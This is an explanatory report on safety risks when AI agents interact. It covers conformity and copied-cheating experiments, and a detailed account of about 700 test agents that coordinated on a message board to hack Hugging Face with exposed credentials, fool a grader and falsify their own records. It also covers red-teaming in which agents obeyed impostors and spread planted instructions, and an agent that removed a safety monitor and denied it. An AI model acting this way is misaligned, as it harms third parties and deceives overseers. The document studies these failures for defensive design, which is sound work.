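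In the main scenario, honest agents dismissed the alert with a probability of about 0.53 when there were no committed agents. This rose gradually to 0.61 with two committed agents, 0.66 with four and 0.69 with six, and the researchers found no sharp threshold. They called a group "captured" if at least three quarters of its honest agents chose to dismiss in three successive rounds. They did four 20-round runs for each number of committed agents from one to six. Groups were captured in none of the runs with one or two committed agents, two of the four runs with three or with five, and all four runs with four or with six. Chance clearly played a part, and even a group without committed agents occasionally met the criterion.

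Agents' judgments when alone poorly predicted what the group would do. Two alerts differed only in whether a minor log entry was missing or had arrived late and matched the other records. A lone agent dismissed the alert with probability 0.39 when the entry was missing and 0.34 when it was late. In a group of honest agents, the probabilities were about 0.26 and 0.54. Interaction reversed the order and widened the gap before any committed agent joined.

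The group's earlier behaviour was a better guide. From the honest rounds, Magistrali and Shani measured g(d), the average probability that an agent dismisses an alert after d of its last five partners did so. If k of N agents always dismiss and the rest do so with probability m, a partner dismisses with probability

φ = ((N − k)m + k)/N.

With four committed agents among 12 and an m of 0.65, for example, φ is about 0.77. The forecast is the value of m that reproduces itself:

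m = Σ P(d | φ) · g(d),

where P(d | φ) is the binomial probability of seeing d dismissals in five encounters. The forecasts for two, four and five committed agents were all within 0.008 of the measured averages. A constant guess of 0.65 would also have met the researchers' looser standard of 0.05, but with an average error about five times as large.

A clear rule protected agents much better than judgment did. When a policy forbade dismissing an alert with a missing audit record, honest agents dismissed it about 1 per cent of the time, even with six silent dissenters. This rose to about 5 per cent when the dissenters also gave arguments. Vaid's agents broke an equally clear rule, but breaking it was their only way to pass every test.

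These results may not apply to other agents. The prompt rewarded agents for matching their partner and penalised them for differing, so the experiment could not show whether they would conform without these incentives. All the group experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Three other model families' answers to these alerts were too one-sided to test the forecast.

### How large the minority must be

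De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found conformity without any instruction to agree. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. In each step, they told one agent what all the others thought and asked for its own view. The probability that it chose the first opinion closely followed

P = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

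Here m is the first opinion's lead in the group, from −1 to 1, β is the strength of the pull towards the majority, and h is the model's own leaning. If β is large enough and h small enough, a group can stay on the side it would not have chosen from an even start. The researchers call this misalignment, but the opinion need not be harmful.

On a question about how to classify gender, adding 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 changed the majority view, and the change lasted after they left. Those 35 agents were not a small minority, since they made up 41 per cent of the enlarged group. On a question about energy sources, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect. Magistrali and Shani's groups also returned on average to near their earlier behaviour after the committed agents left, whether those agents had stayed for 5 rounds or 30. Removing a bad influence may therefore be enough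 for one model and question but not for another.

In experiments on arbitrary conventions, such as which of two words to use, the share of committed agents needed to change a group's choice varied widely. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports a range from 2 per cent with one model to 67 per cent with another. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found that 3 per cent of agents could move a group of DeepSeek models from one word to another, but moving it back took more than 63 per cent. Moving the group to a third word first sometimes required fewer committed agents in total, though this was true of fewer than one in ten such routes. A designer therefore cannot assume that a group is safe as long as bad agents stay below some fixed share.

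### Trusting agents with the same label

Agents may also give more weight to peers that seem to belong to their own group. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, asked 12 open models questions with one correct answer each, after showing them the same wrong answer from seven peers. The groups were AI systems and humans, different families of models, or "blue" and "green". The table shows how often a model switched from its own answer to the wrong one, averaged over the three kinds of group.

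| Seven peers who are wrong | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| No group named | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Same group as the model | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Other group | 7.6% | 5.6% |

The meaningless colours were enough to produce the effect, with rates of 16.4 per cent for the model's own colour and 4.2 per cent for the other. Asking the models to reason first removed most of the effect. The study did not include larger commercial models, which may behave differently.

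One dissenting peer with the correct answer did not reliably help. When the dissenter belonged to the same group as the wrong majority, it made no significant difference. When the majority was from the model's own group and the dissenter from the other, the model adopted the wrong answer 21.4 per cent of the time, more often than with no dissenter. An honest warning like those in Vaid's experiments might be less effective, or backfire, if it comes from another company's agent.

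Labels that suggest good character have a similar weakness. When Soffer and colleagues described the peers that gave wrong answers as "safety-aligned", conformity rose from 13.3 to 19.6 per cent. A supplier's agent can easily claim to be a safety-aligned model from the same family as the hospital's, so the hospital's agent should ignore the claim unless someone can verify it.

### Spreading cooperation

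If agents pick up bad conduct from one another, they may pick up good conduct too. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a game between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, each team discussed whether to cooperate with the other and then voted. Both teams gained 3 points if both cooperated and lost 3 if neither did. If only one cooperated, it lost 6 and the other gained 6. Some rounds counted for several times as many points, which made betrayal more tempting.

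The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on a larger model's arguments for cooperation. They placed one trained copy, which they call a seed agent, among four ordinary copies. The team's cooperation rate rose from 24.8 to 62.2 per cent, and a team made up entirely of seed agents cooperated 95.6 per cent of the time. Five copies trained instead on general reasoning examples cooperated only 31 per cent of the time.

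A seed also casts one of the five votes, so it can raise the rate without persuading anyone. To separate the two effects, Hsing and colleagues let the seed state its vote but not argue for it. Cooperation was then 38 per cent, so about two thirds of the increase depended on the arguments.

Some of the effect also remained without the seeds. In teams that had reached stable cooperation with one seed, the rate fell from 92.6 to 64.3 per cent after an ordinary copy replaced the seed. This was well above the usual 24.8 per cent, but these teams had already been unusually cooperative and could still see the result of the previous round.

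Seeds were less effective when agents dealt in private pairs. In a simulated economy of 100 agents that traded food to survive, 38.2 per cent of dealings between ordinary agents led to a trade when half the population were seeds, compared with 34.8 per cent without seeds. A seed's argument reaches everyone in a team discussion, but only one agent at a time in private dealings. The hospital's agent would have a similar problem if it tried to improve a market of strangers by setting a good example.

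The same method can also reduce cooperation. When the researchers trained a seed to argue against cooperation and placed it among ordinary Llama 3.1 8B agents, the ordinary agents' cooperation rate fell from 62 to 13 per cent. More cooperation is not always better, since a seed that made the hospital's agents more willing to agree with suppliers could also make them quicker to accept a split order.

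### Testing agents in company

A developer that tested GPT-5.6 Luna alone would have recorded a cheating rate of 7 per cent and missed its behaviour in a team. A more informative test would give the agent the same task in four conditions: working alone, shown honest work, shown a cheat that was accepted, and shown a cheat that was rejected. It should also let the agent try again after an honest failure, since that is when GPT-5.5 began to cheat. Tests of groups should keep the memory, labels and message channels of the real system, because each can change the result.

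Such experiments cannot show how often a first cheat arises in real use. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, which many agents joined, are a different kind of evidence.

Testing each partner for bad intent would also miss much of this risk. The ordinary agents in Vaid's experiments weren't instructed to corrupt their teammates, and each was trying to finish its own task. In the hospital, split orders could spread through the shared log even if every purchasing agent were loyal and every supplier honest.

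## Observed cases: the Hugging Face attack and agents in live use

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, and they had never dealt with one another before. No experimenter told them to recruit one another. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. When they write that an agent "believed" or "wanted" something, they rely mostly on the reasoning the agent wrote down as it worked.

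### From a request for help to an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. By mistake, an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs were impossible to break into that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate environments, but they all fetched software from the same internal store. Some discovered they could leave messages there for others to find.

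An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, started the main message board on the evening of 8 July. It had concluded that its task was impossible and had noticed traces of other agents that might be working on the same problem. Its first message asked for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found the board and posted over a thousand messages. Together they worked out how to calculate the proof for any task without breaking into anything.

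The agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected an automatic grader to check their records and fail anyone who had obtained the proof by another route. So instead of simply submitting these answers, many began looking for a way to fool the grader. On the morning of 9 July, PHASEONE10841 found a dataset on Hugging Face that recorded another model's attempts at a similar test. The owner had to approve each request for access, so PHASEONE10841 asked whether anyone on the board had Hugging Face credentials. This request, made about nine hours after PHASEONE10841 had asked for help with its own task, started a search for a way into someone else's data.

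An agent called 38148C took up the search the next day and found working credentials left exposed on the internet. Early on 11 July, it also found a weakness in Hugging Face's servers. Another agent, MARB051, was working on a different plan to interfere with the grader when it saw the news. It decided the discovery mattered more, switched to the attack and set up a place on the board to organise it. Hundreds of other agents joined that day.

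The investigators counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90 per cent of them took part, some perhaps only briefly. About 1,200 agents used the board during the period studied, including some that stopped running before the attack.

The agents that found the board had usually received impossible tasks and were already looking for ways to cheat, so these figures do not mean that nine in ten agents would join any attack they came across. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were 6 per cent of them.

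These agents were good teammates by the standard of Stone and colleagues' challenge, though their cooperation harmed Hugging Face. They had no agreed code at first, but within four days they had developed formats for questions and replies, ways to share files, and commands such as HOLD and VETO. The first agent to create a personal mailbox never received a message in it. Another had the same idea a few hours later, and this time others copied it. The investigators believe the group achieved things that even a long-running agent could not have achieved alone.

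### The reasons agents gave

The investigators used an AI model to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons, and the investigators did not check the sorting in detail.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the grader or access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
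| To obtain shared tools or credentials | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| To help peers or strengthen the group | 21 |

The main reason was to understand the grader for about 60 of the 100, and to find solutions or other agents' records for about 30. This revises the earlier account in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, which reported that the goal was to steal test solutions. In its own analysis, cited in the same article, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

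Only a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment, so most apparently joined without being told to. They saw a promising project and looked for a way to contribute, much as agents in Vaid's experiments copied accepted cheats without anyone urging them to.

Many agents also tried to help their peers. They posted discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some passed on their notes as their runs were ending. The investigators found a few explicit trades of favours, but no sign that agents were leaving the work to others. This behaviour helped an attack spread, although a designer of cooperative agents would normally welcome it.

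Agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote that the attack was out of scope, but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It treated other agents' conduct as a justification, although those agents had no more authority than it did.

According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained the proof, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had already calculated. Hundreds of agents had accepted a mistaken belief that the grader would check this, which came from reading about the test, and that mistake led to the attack.

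### Pressure on agents with little to lose

Some projects to defeat the grader needed volunteers to risk their own tasks. For example, an agent might have to shut down the program it was supposed to break into, with no way to restore it if the experiment failed. A coordinating agent appointed recruiters to find volunteers, often among agents with little computing budget left. Recruiters also approached agents that had already seen a calculated answer. The group called these agents "poisoned" because it expected the grader to fail them whatever they did.

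An agent called KAM1196A promised to run one of these experiments, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent replied that KAM1196A was already poisoned and had no score to lose, that the results would save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that fairness favoured going ahead. It seems to have run the experiment, although the investigators could not confirm this.

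One of the other volunteers still had a very large budget but agreed to end its run early after other agents urged it to sacrifice itself. Another tried to restart its own environment at a peer's request and stopped running immediately afterwards. The rest of the group then warned everyone not to repeat the test.

Most of the documented pressure concerned these experiments rather than the attack on Hugging Face itself. The recruiters appear to have believed what they said, but their main argument was wrong. A "poisoned" agent could still have passed, because no grader was checking for the reason they feared. So knowing the recruiters were sincere would not have protected the volunteers.

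By the same argument, defences based only on an agent's own payoff are weak when the agent expects to fail whatever it does. It has nothing to lose, so any gamble that might help its peers looks worthwhile. One remedy would be to let agents report that a task is impossible and credit them when they are right. They would then have something to lose by joining a scheme to cheat.

### Signed messages

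Anyone could post on the board under any name. On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and triggered an unwanted action. A different agent wrote that names on the board were unreliable because anybody could use them.

The agents solved this with digital signatures. An agent creates two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. It signs a message with the secret key, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature is genuine and that the message has not changed. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages.

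Signatures let agents confirm that messages came from the same key holder, but nothing outside the board connected the key to a particular agent, so an impostor could have claimed a name before its usual owner did. At least one agent also seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

A request can carry a properly checked signature and still be illegitimate, and formal identity standards have the same limitation. The agent that introduced the signature scheme was helping to coordinate that day's hacking. The investigators think it introduced signatures so that others could verify its orders to wait, proceed or stop. Signatures probably made the group better organised without making its aims safer.

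### Refusals and a veto

A few agents did hold back for ethical reasons. One came across a Hugging Face account containing harmful datasets. It reasoned that another agent probably controlled the account and might be trying to reach hidden records. Although it was unsure what the other agent wanted, it judged the activity malicious from what it had seen and stayed out entirely.

Another agent found that it could restart or delete computers Hugging Face was using. It decided not to because of the ethical risk, but kept using credentials it had no right to use.

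In a third case, an agent considered sending a polite email to a real person, the owner of a private dataset, to ask for access. It had access to an email account through a computing environment that the group had broken into. The agent worried that the email might be social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up access or information, so it asked the board to approve or veto the plan. 38148C vetoed it as unwanted contact or social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea.

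38148C had also found the exposed credentials and the weakness in Hugging Face's servers. It vetoed deceiving a person but was willing to break into a company's systems. That veto was valuable, but one good decision doesn't show that an agent is generally trustworthy.

These cases show that some agents could recognise wrongdoing and change course while their peers carried on, and that one objection could stop a plan, at least when the agent proposing it had asked for objections. It is unclear why these agents refused when hundreds of others joined, because an agent's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its decision, and some of the published passages are the investigators' paraphrases. There are also too few examples to estimate how often agents held back.

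Inviting objections also did little good when nobody had time to respond. One agent announced a riskier plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. Another found credentials for a cloud service, noted that the board had not forbidden their use, and concluded that it could check what they gave access to. The agents were looking to the board for permission that only OpenAI or the systems' owners could give.

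The investigators found no agent that warned a human. They found between three and six cases in which an agent briefly considered it. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no user to tell. None looked further for someone to contact, and some agents took their concerns to the board instead.

An agent should therefore report an improper request as well as refuse it. If the hospital's purchasing agent rejects a split order but tells nobody, the supplier can make the same offer to another of the hospital's agents. The purchasing agent needs a named person to contact and instructions that make reporting part of its job.

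### What the investigators could examine

OpenAI chose the period the outside investigators would study. The agreed dates ran from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the records were from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. OpenAI has said agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May and continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. The investigation did not cover either activity.

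It also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. One researcher mentioned that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases. That might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers so readily, but the investigators could not pursue it.

About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated after the incident. The investigators could not question it or repeat the test with changes, such as giving the agents only tasks they could solve. They therefore cannot tell how much the board, the impossible tasks and the training each influenced the agents. Vaid's experiments offer better evidence on whether seeing one agent cheat causes others to cheat, because Vaid controlled what each agent saw.

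Most of the agents were also only partly strangers to one another. They had never communicated before, but they were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. The investigators suggest that this shared background may explain why the agents often understood very short messages from one another. Two purchasing agents built by different companies would have less in common. The incident is therefore stronger evidence about how copies of one model can cooperate than about how an agent would treat an unfamiliar partner with different goals.

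The investigators had records from about 1,300 agents, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the remaining 5 per cent or so of the agents, did most of the reading. It sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, and in one case its account did not make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. The investigators checked samples by hand, but they cannot rule out that the model misled them. They warn that its summaries may have made the agents' reasoning look too innocent or their teamwork too impressive.

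The records were fairly complete. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and matched 99 to agents in their collection, though a few matches were less certain. The overall scale of the incident is therefore better established than the detailed classification of motives.

### Objections to the report's independence

Critics argued that the investigation should not be called independent. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions in advance and could remove any non-public information. It could also decide whether to invite the same investigators back after a future incident, which gave them a reason to avoid offending it. One objection was that the investigators should have withdrawn if OpenAI would not let them study earlier events, since agents were already using a message board by 26 June.

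Wijk and colleagues acknowledge part of this criticism. They write that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies and that they did not want to discourage companies from allowing such investigations. These concerns affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. But they stand by their conclusions on the questions they studied, and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where they note it. They accepted no payment, although OpenAI provided about $400,000 in free computing credits for the analysis.

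OpenAI also gave them more access when they asked for it. They were due to spend two days at the company, but OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit it gave them nearly 1,200 records, because their previous collection had covered only a minority of the agents' activity. With the larger collection, they discovered that some agents had falsified parts of their own records.

That finding reflects poorly on OpenAI, so the company's influence did not keep everything embarrassing out of the report. The critics have a stronger case about what the investigators had no chance to examine. The report is informative about one week in July, but much less so about how typical that week was.

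### Six agents and twenty researchers

The agents on the board rarely considered whether their peers had authority to give them orders. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in agents that worked for particular people. They ran six agents on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, lasting memory and messaging services. Each agent had its own virtual computer, an email account and access to the chat service Discord, and could run commands and rewrite its own instructions. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

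Each agent had an owner who set it up and controlled its permissions. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail, so most of the unfamiliar parties were people rather than other agents. The results still matter for interactions between agents, because a dishonest agent could send the same messages.

The agents often obeyed people who were not their owners. Two of them listed files, transferred data and ran commands for a researcher, although this did not benefit their owner. They generally refused only when a request looked obviously suspicious. Another agent, Ash, gave a researcher a list of 124 emails after the researcher complained about a lost message, accused Ash of breaching privacy and said time was running out. Ash then handed over the full text of nine emails unrelated to the researcher.

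How a researcher worded a request could matter more than what it would reveal. An agent called Jarvis refused to give out a Social Security number from an email when a researcher asked for it directly, but provided the whole email, without removing the number, when the researcher asked for that.

Ash was also inconsistent about checking identity. When a researcher changed their Discord display name to match the owner's, Ash noticed that the user ID was wrong and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier attempt, and it accepted the researcher as its owner without checking the ID. It deleted its memory and instruction files, changed its name and gave the researcher administrative control.

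In another test, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" on which agents should behave in particular ways. Ash then tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It also shared the constitution with another agent without being asked. An agent can therefore pass on harmful instructions without any harmful aim, because it trusts the document that contains them.

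### When the agents behaved well

The agents also resisted several attacks. One refused to broadcast hidden instructions to other agents, whether a researcher put them in coded text, an image or a false system message. An agent also refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even after the researcher called it a harmless exercise. Jarvis, which had revealed the Social Security number, refused to alter stored emails directly when a researcher pressed it.

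In one case, an agent helped another become more careful. A researcher made similar file requests to two agents, Doug and Mira. Doug refused and Mira complied. When the two later compared notes, Doug warned Mira that the requests looked like an attempt to learn about their systems. Mira decided that being a genuine research contact did not entitle someone to make such requests, and said it would stop complying. The same distinction applies at the hospital, where a supplier can be who it claims to be and still have no authority to change the approval rules.

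Shapira and colleagues set out to show what could go wrong and did not measure how often. They did not record every unsuccessful attack, and several researchers had failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded. The software was at an early stage, so better tools could prevent some of the agents' failures. For instance, a fixed list of verified user IDs would have helped against the false display name.

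The agents Doug and Mira correctly rejected a false story but checked it poorly. A researcher emailed them, pretending to be their owner, and claimed that an impostor had taken over the owner's email and Discord accounts. The agents confirmed their decision by messaging the owner's Discord account, but if the story had been true, the impostor would have answered. They also took each other's agreement as reassurance, although both were relying on the same account.

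They refused every alternative proof of identity the researcher offered, so an owner who really had lost the account could not have convinced them. The hospital's agent could face the same problem if a message from a regular supplier gave new bank details. Replying to that message would prove little if someone had taken over the supplier's account. The agent would do better to ask the purchasing manager to call a telephone number the hospital already had on file.

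## Written rules and identity checks for agents that meet strangers

The phone number on file is useful because the hospital chose to trust it before any stranger got in touch. Developers also decide some questions of trust in advance by writing down whose instructions their models should follow and how to treat messages from everyone else.

### Whose instructions count

OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work. The previous year's edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), gives the full ranking of instructions. Root rules come first, and nothing in a conversation can override them. System, developer and user instructions follow in that order, then guidelines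 that context can override. Tool outputs, file attachments and quoted text come last and have no authority by default, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information. Mowshowitz compared the old and new editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found this hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged".

A message from another company's agent would normally reach the hospital's agent as a tool output. The hospital's agent should then treat "Issue two orders of $7,000" as information about what the supplier wants, and has no duty to act on it. This depends on the hospital's software, which labels each message with its source. If the software pasted the supplier's messages into the purchasing manager's side of the conversation, they would carry the manager's authority. OpenAI asks its models to watch for such pasted text, but warns developers that a model may find it extremely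 difficult to tell from real instructions.

A principal can also give authority to an outside source. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the model to follow the security instructions on a company web page, but an attacker has added an instruction to switch off two-factor authentication. The model should ask before doing this, since the user probably didn't mean to authorise it. Similarly, if the manager tells the hospital's agent to follow the supplier's ordering instructions, the agent should follow them on which form to fill in but not on the approval limit.

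Text from a source with no authority over an agent can still give the agent a good reason to act. Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, published an email from an AI agent that had read the sign-up forms of Lemmy, a network of discussion sites. By the agent's count, 8 of 257 forms contained an instruction meant to catch bots, such as a request to answer 24+24. An agent that obeys the instruction reveals that it is a bot, while one that ignores all embedded instructions passes the check. But the agent that passes has still learned that the site's owner wants to keep bots out, which the owner is entitled to decide.

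### Good faith and group pressure

OpenAI's 2025 rules tell models to assume good intentions from users and developers. With outsiders, the model should instead consider how trustworthy the "counterparty" is, and be wary if the counterparty asks for information the task does not require. The model may follow instructions in a tool's output when the user clearly intended it to and the risk is low. If the user might have intended this but the instructions could have serious side effects, the model should ask the user first. The hospital's agent can therefore fill in a stranger's order form without an investigation, but should check before it sends money to a new account.

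Under the same rules, a model can rarely justify an action by saying that other agents are doing it too. A message without authority cannot change how the model interprets a higher rule, whether the message contains a command, a moral plea or a clever argument. The model's own earlier messages also lack authority, so having gone along once does not give it permission to continue. If it cannot finish a task within the limits it was given, it should tell the user and ask for approval. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had followed this rule, they would have reported that their tasks were impossible.

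An agent could get around a limit by delegating work. Under the 2025 rules, an agent that delegates must ensure that its sub-agents and any third parties keep to the same limits and stop when told to. Mowshowitz notes that the 2026 edition adds a rule against getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. The hospital's agent would therefore not be allowed to ask a colleague to place the second half of a split order.

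The 2026 edition also has a new root-level section on human oversight. According to *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the model must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct or stop it, and must not hide relevant information from them. If it notices signs of dangerous or hidden behaviour, it should raise the concern through a proper channel where one exists. The 2025 edition bars the model from enforcing the law on its own initiative, including by whistleblowing. Together these rules suggest that the hospital's agent should report a split order to the hospital and let people decide whether to report it to the authorities.

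Making the manager the agent's only contact works badly if the manager is splitting orders, as staff did at the veterans' hospital in Georgia. The hospital should therefore give its agent a second contact, such as the compliance office.

Users can now explicitly override the rule on limiting side effects, which has changed from a root rule to a user-level one. By default, the model still needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that burden the user heavily or harm others beyond what social norms allow. Mowshowitz dislikes the change, though its practical effect may be small because users could already approve side effects when they set the limits of a task.

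### Rules and character

Anthropic's constitution sets out how its Claude models should think and behave. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's Spec, which he describes as a set of principles and rules of action. He thinks the October revision may have widened the contrast.

An agent that follows written rules might refuse the split order because the supplier has no authority over the approval limit, while one that relies on good character might refuse because an honest employee would not help anyone evade it. The two agents are more likely to differ when no rule fits. A rule is easier to check afterwards, but good character might cover cases that nobody foresaw.

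OpenAI does not simply train its models to do whatever seems best for society. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it argues that if models chose which instructions to obey on that basis, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But OpenAI also wants more than literal obedience because, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgment for situations their instructions do not address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

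Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model what to do in hard cases. For example, it can be hard to judge whether two purchases are really one requirement that was split, because the answer depends on what the buyer knew at the time. The experiments on copied cheating do not settle which approach works better, since one Claude model readily copied the cheating, a newer one never did, and OpenAI's models also varied widely.

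### Tests of whether models comply

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week before the revision, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

OpenAI has also tested whether its models resist instructions from sources without authority. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99 per cent against direct attacks and 97.13 per cent against indirect ones, where the hostile instruction is in outside material that the agent processes, such as a stranger's message. If the score is the share of attacks the model resists, and each attempt is independent, a stranger that tried 24 times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts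 are seldom independent, and an attacker can learn from each failure.

We also learn little from the score about the split order, which the supplier's agent proposes openly as a business suggestion. The hospital's agent may agree to it without ever mistaking the supplier for its principal. Deference to rank is a separate weakness. Burton (2026), in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, reports that in simulated conversations, lower-status agents were more likely to follow harmful requests. A stranger could try to exploit this by claiming to be senior.

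### What an identity check establishes

Rules about authority are useful only if an agent can tell who sent a message. The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol is an open standard for communication between agents built by different companies. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes these agents as "potentially opaque" because they are meant to work together without access to each other's internals. A2A therefore does not provide the access to a partner's code that program equilibrium requires.

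An agent introduces itself through an agent card, a short file that other programs can find at a standard location on its server. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the card must give the agent's name, description, version, skills, capabilities and technical details for contacting it. Provider information, security schemes and digital signatures are optional, so a card can meet the requirements without stating who runs the agent.

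AG2's developer guide *Card signing* explains that signing the card ties its contents to a key the reader already trusts. Without a signature, somebody could alter the card to redirect messages to another server, remove a login requirement or advertise skills the agent does not have. A secure connection protects the card only in transit, while a signature still works after someone has stored the card or passed it through a directory.

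But a buyer that has never met a supplier may have no key it already trusts. An impostor could sign with its own key under somebody else's name, as on the Hugging Face attackers' message board. The hospital has to get the real key some other way, such as from a signed contract or an organisation that checks companies' identities. A2A does not mandate how to verify cards and leaves credentials to whoever builds the system, according to SecureW2's *A2A Protocol Security*. SecureW2 sells security products, so it has an interest in stressing this gap, but its account is consistent with the card's optional fields.

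An agent's card may also list a skill that the agent doesn't have permission to use. The supplier's agent may be able to negotiate discounts even though the supplier never authorised it to offer 3 per cent. The hospital could ask the supplier for a signed statement of what the agent may agree to, but would still have to check that the statement is current and covers this deal.

| Question about the supplier's agent | Useful evidence | What remains unknown |
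|---|---|---|
| Who runs it? | A signature that matches a key from a trusted source | Whether that company is honest |
| What may it do? | A signed, current statement of its powers | Whether it will keep within them |
| How has it behaved? | Past deliveries and other buyers' reports | Whether it will behave the same way next time |
| What does it intend? | Only indirect evidence, including its conduct | Whether a different aim would explain the same conduct |

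The hospital can answer the first two questions by checking credentials. Credentials can also deter some exploiters, because the hospital can sue a company it can identify. But a dishonest supplier can still have a valid key and a properly authorised agent.

### Reputations that are cheap to replace

The hospital can learn from a supplier's reputation what its own small orders cannot show, such as whether the supplier delivered after large prepayments. But a reputation is useful only if it is costly to fake or abandon. Suppose an exploiter fills 20 small orders at a loss of $30 each, or $600 in total. It then takes a $14,000 prepayment, delivers nothing and reopens under a new name, making $13,400 each time. Losing the old name would deter it only if that cost more than the prepayment was worth. The exploiter could avoid even the $600 loss by setting up other agents to post false reviews.

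Another email that Schneier published illustrates how easily an agent can get an identity. Its author, an agent that signed itself Tenner, had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. It wrote that identity verification had blocked it "zero times in twenty hours". It said it had set up a working email address without a domain name, bank card or telephone, and that a job market for AI agents had accepted a key it had made thirty seconds earlier. These are the agent's own claims, and Schneier called the two emails "vaguely coherent".

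Other barriers did stop Tenner. One site deleted Tenner's post because the account was less than seven days old, and payment companies took too long to release money. In the job market, the only task it could have completed in time required a stake of $13.27, more than it had. Requiring time or money makes a new identity less useful. But a patient exploiter can wait seven days, and a stake also blocks honest newcomers who don't have the money.

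A reputation can also mislead if a rival posts false complaints about an honest supplier, or if a company earns a good record with one sales agent and then replaces the model or rewrites its instructions under the same name. A record should therefore show who reported each deal, how large it was and which version of the agent handled it.

### The supplier's offer, step by step

Suppose the supplier's agent writes to the hospital and presents a signed card. The agent says that 40 cases of infusion sets remain, offers 3 per cent off the hospital's $14,000 order, and asks for two prepaid invoices of $7,000 each. It also says the purchasing manager has approved this arrangement before.

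The hospital's agent should check whose authority the request carries. The supplier can set its own prices, but it cannot relax the hospital's approval rule. Its statement about the manager is unverified, so the hospital's agent should look for a record of the approval in the hospital's own system. If it finds none, it should ask the manager or someone who can act for the manager. It should do this even if the supplier's card has a valid signature.

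**An agent should refuse requests that would be wrong from any partner.** The hospital needs all $14,000 worth now, so two invoices would break the rule whether the supplier is honest or not. The agent should refuse them before checking stock or references, since good results from those checks could not make them acceptable. It can still pursue the deal by asking the supplier to send one invoice and hold the goods until Monday. Buying half now and half next week to stay under the limit would be the same violation.

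The agent should confirm the supplier's key through a source it already trusts, and check the price, stock figure and bank account without relying on the supplier's agent.

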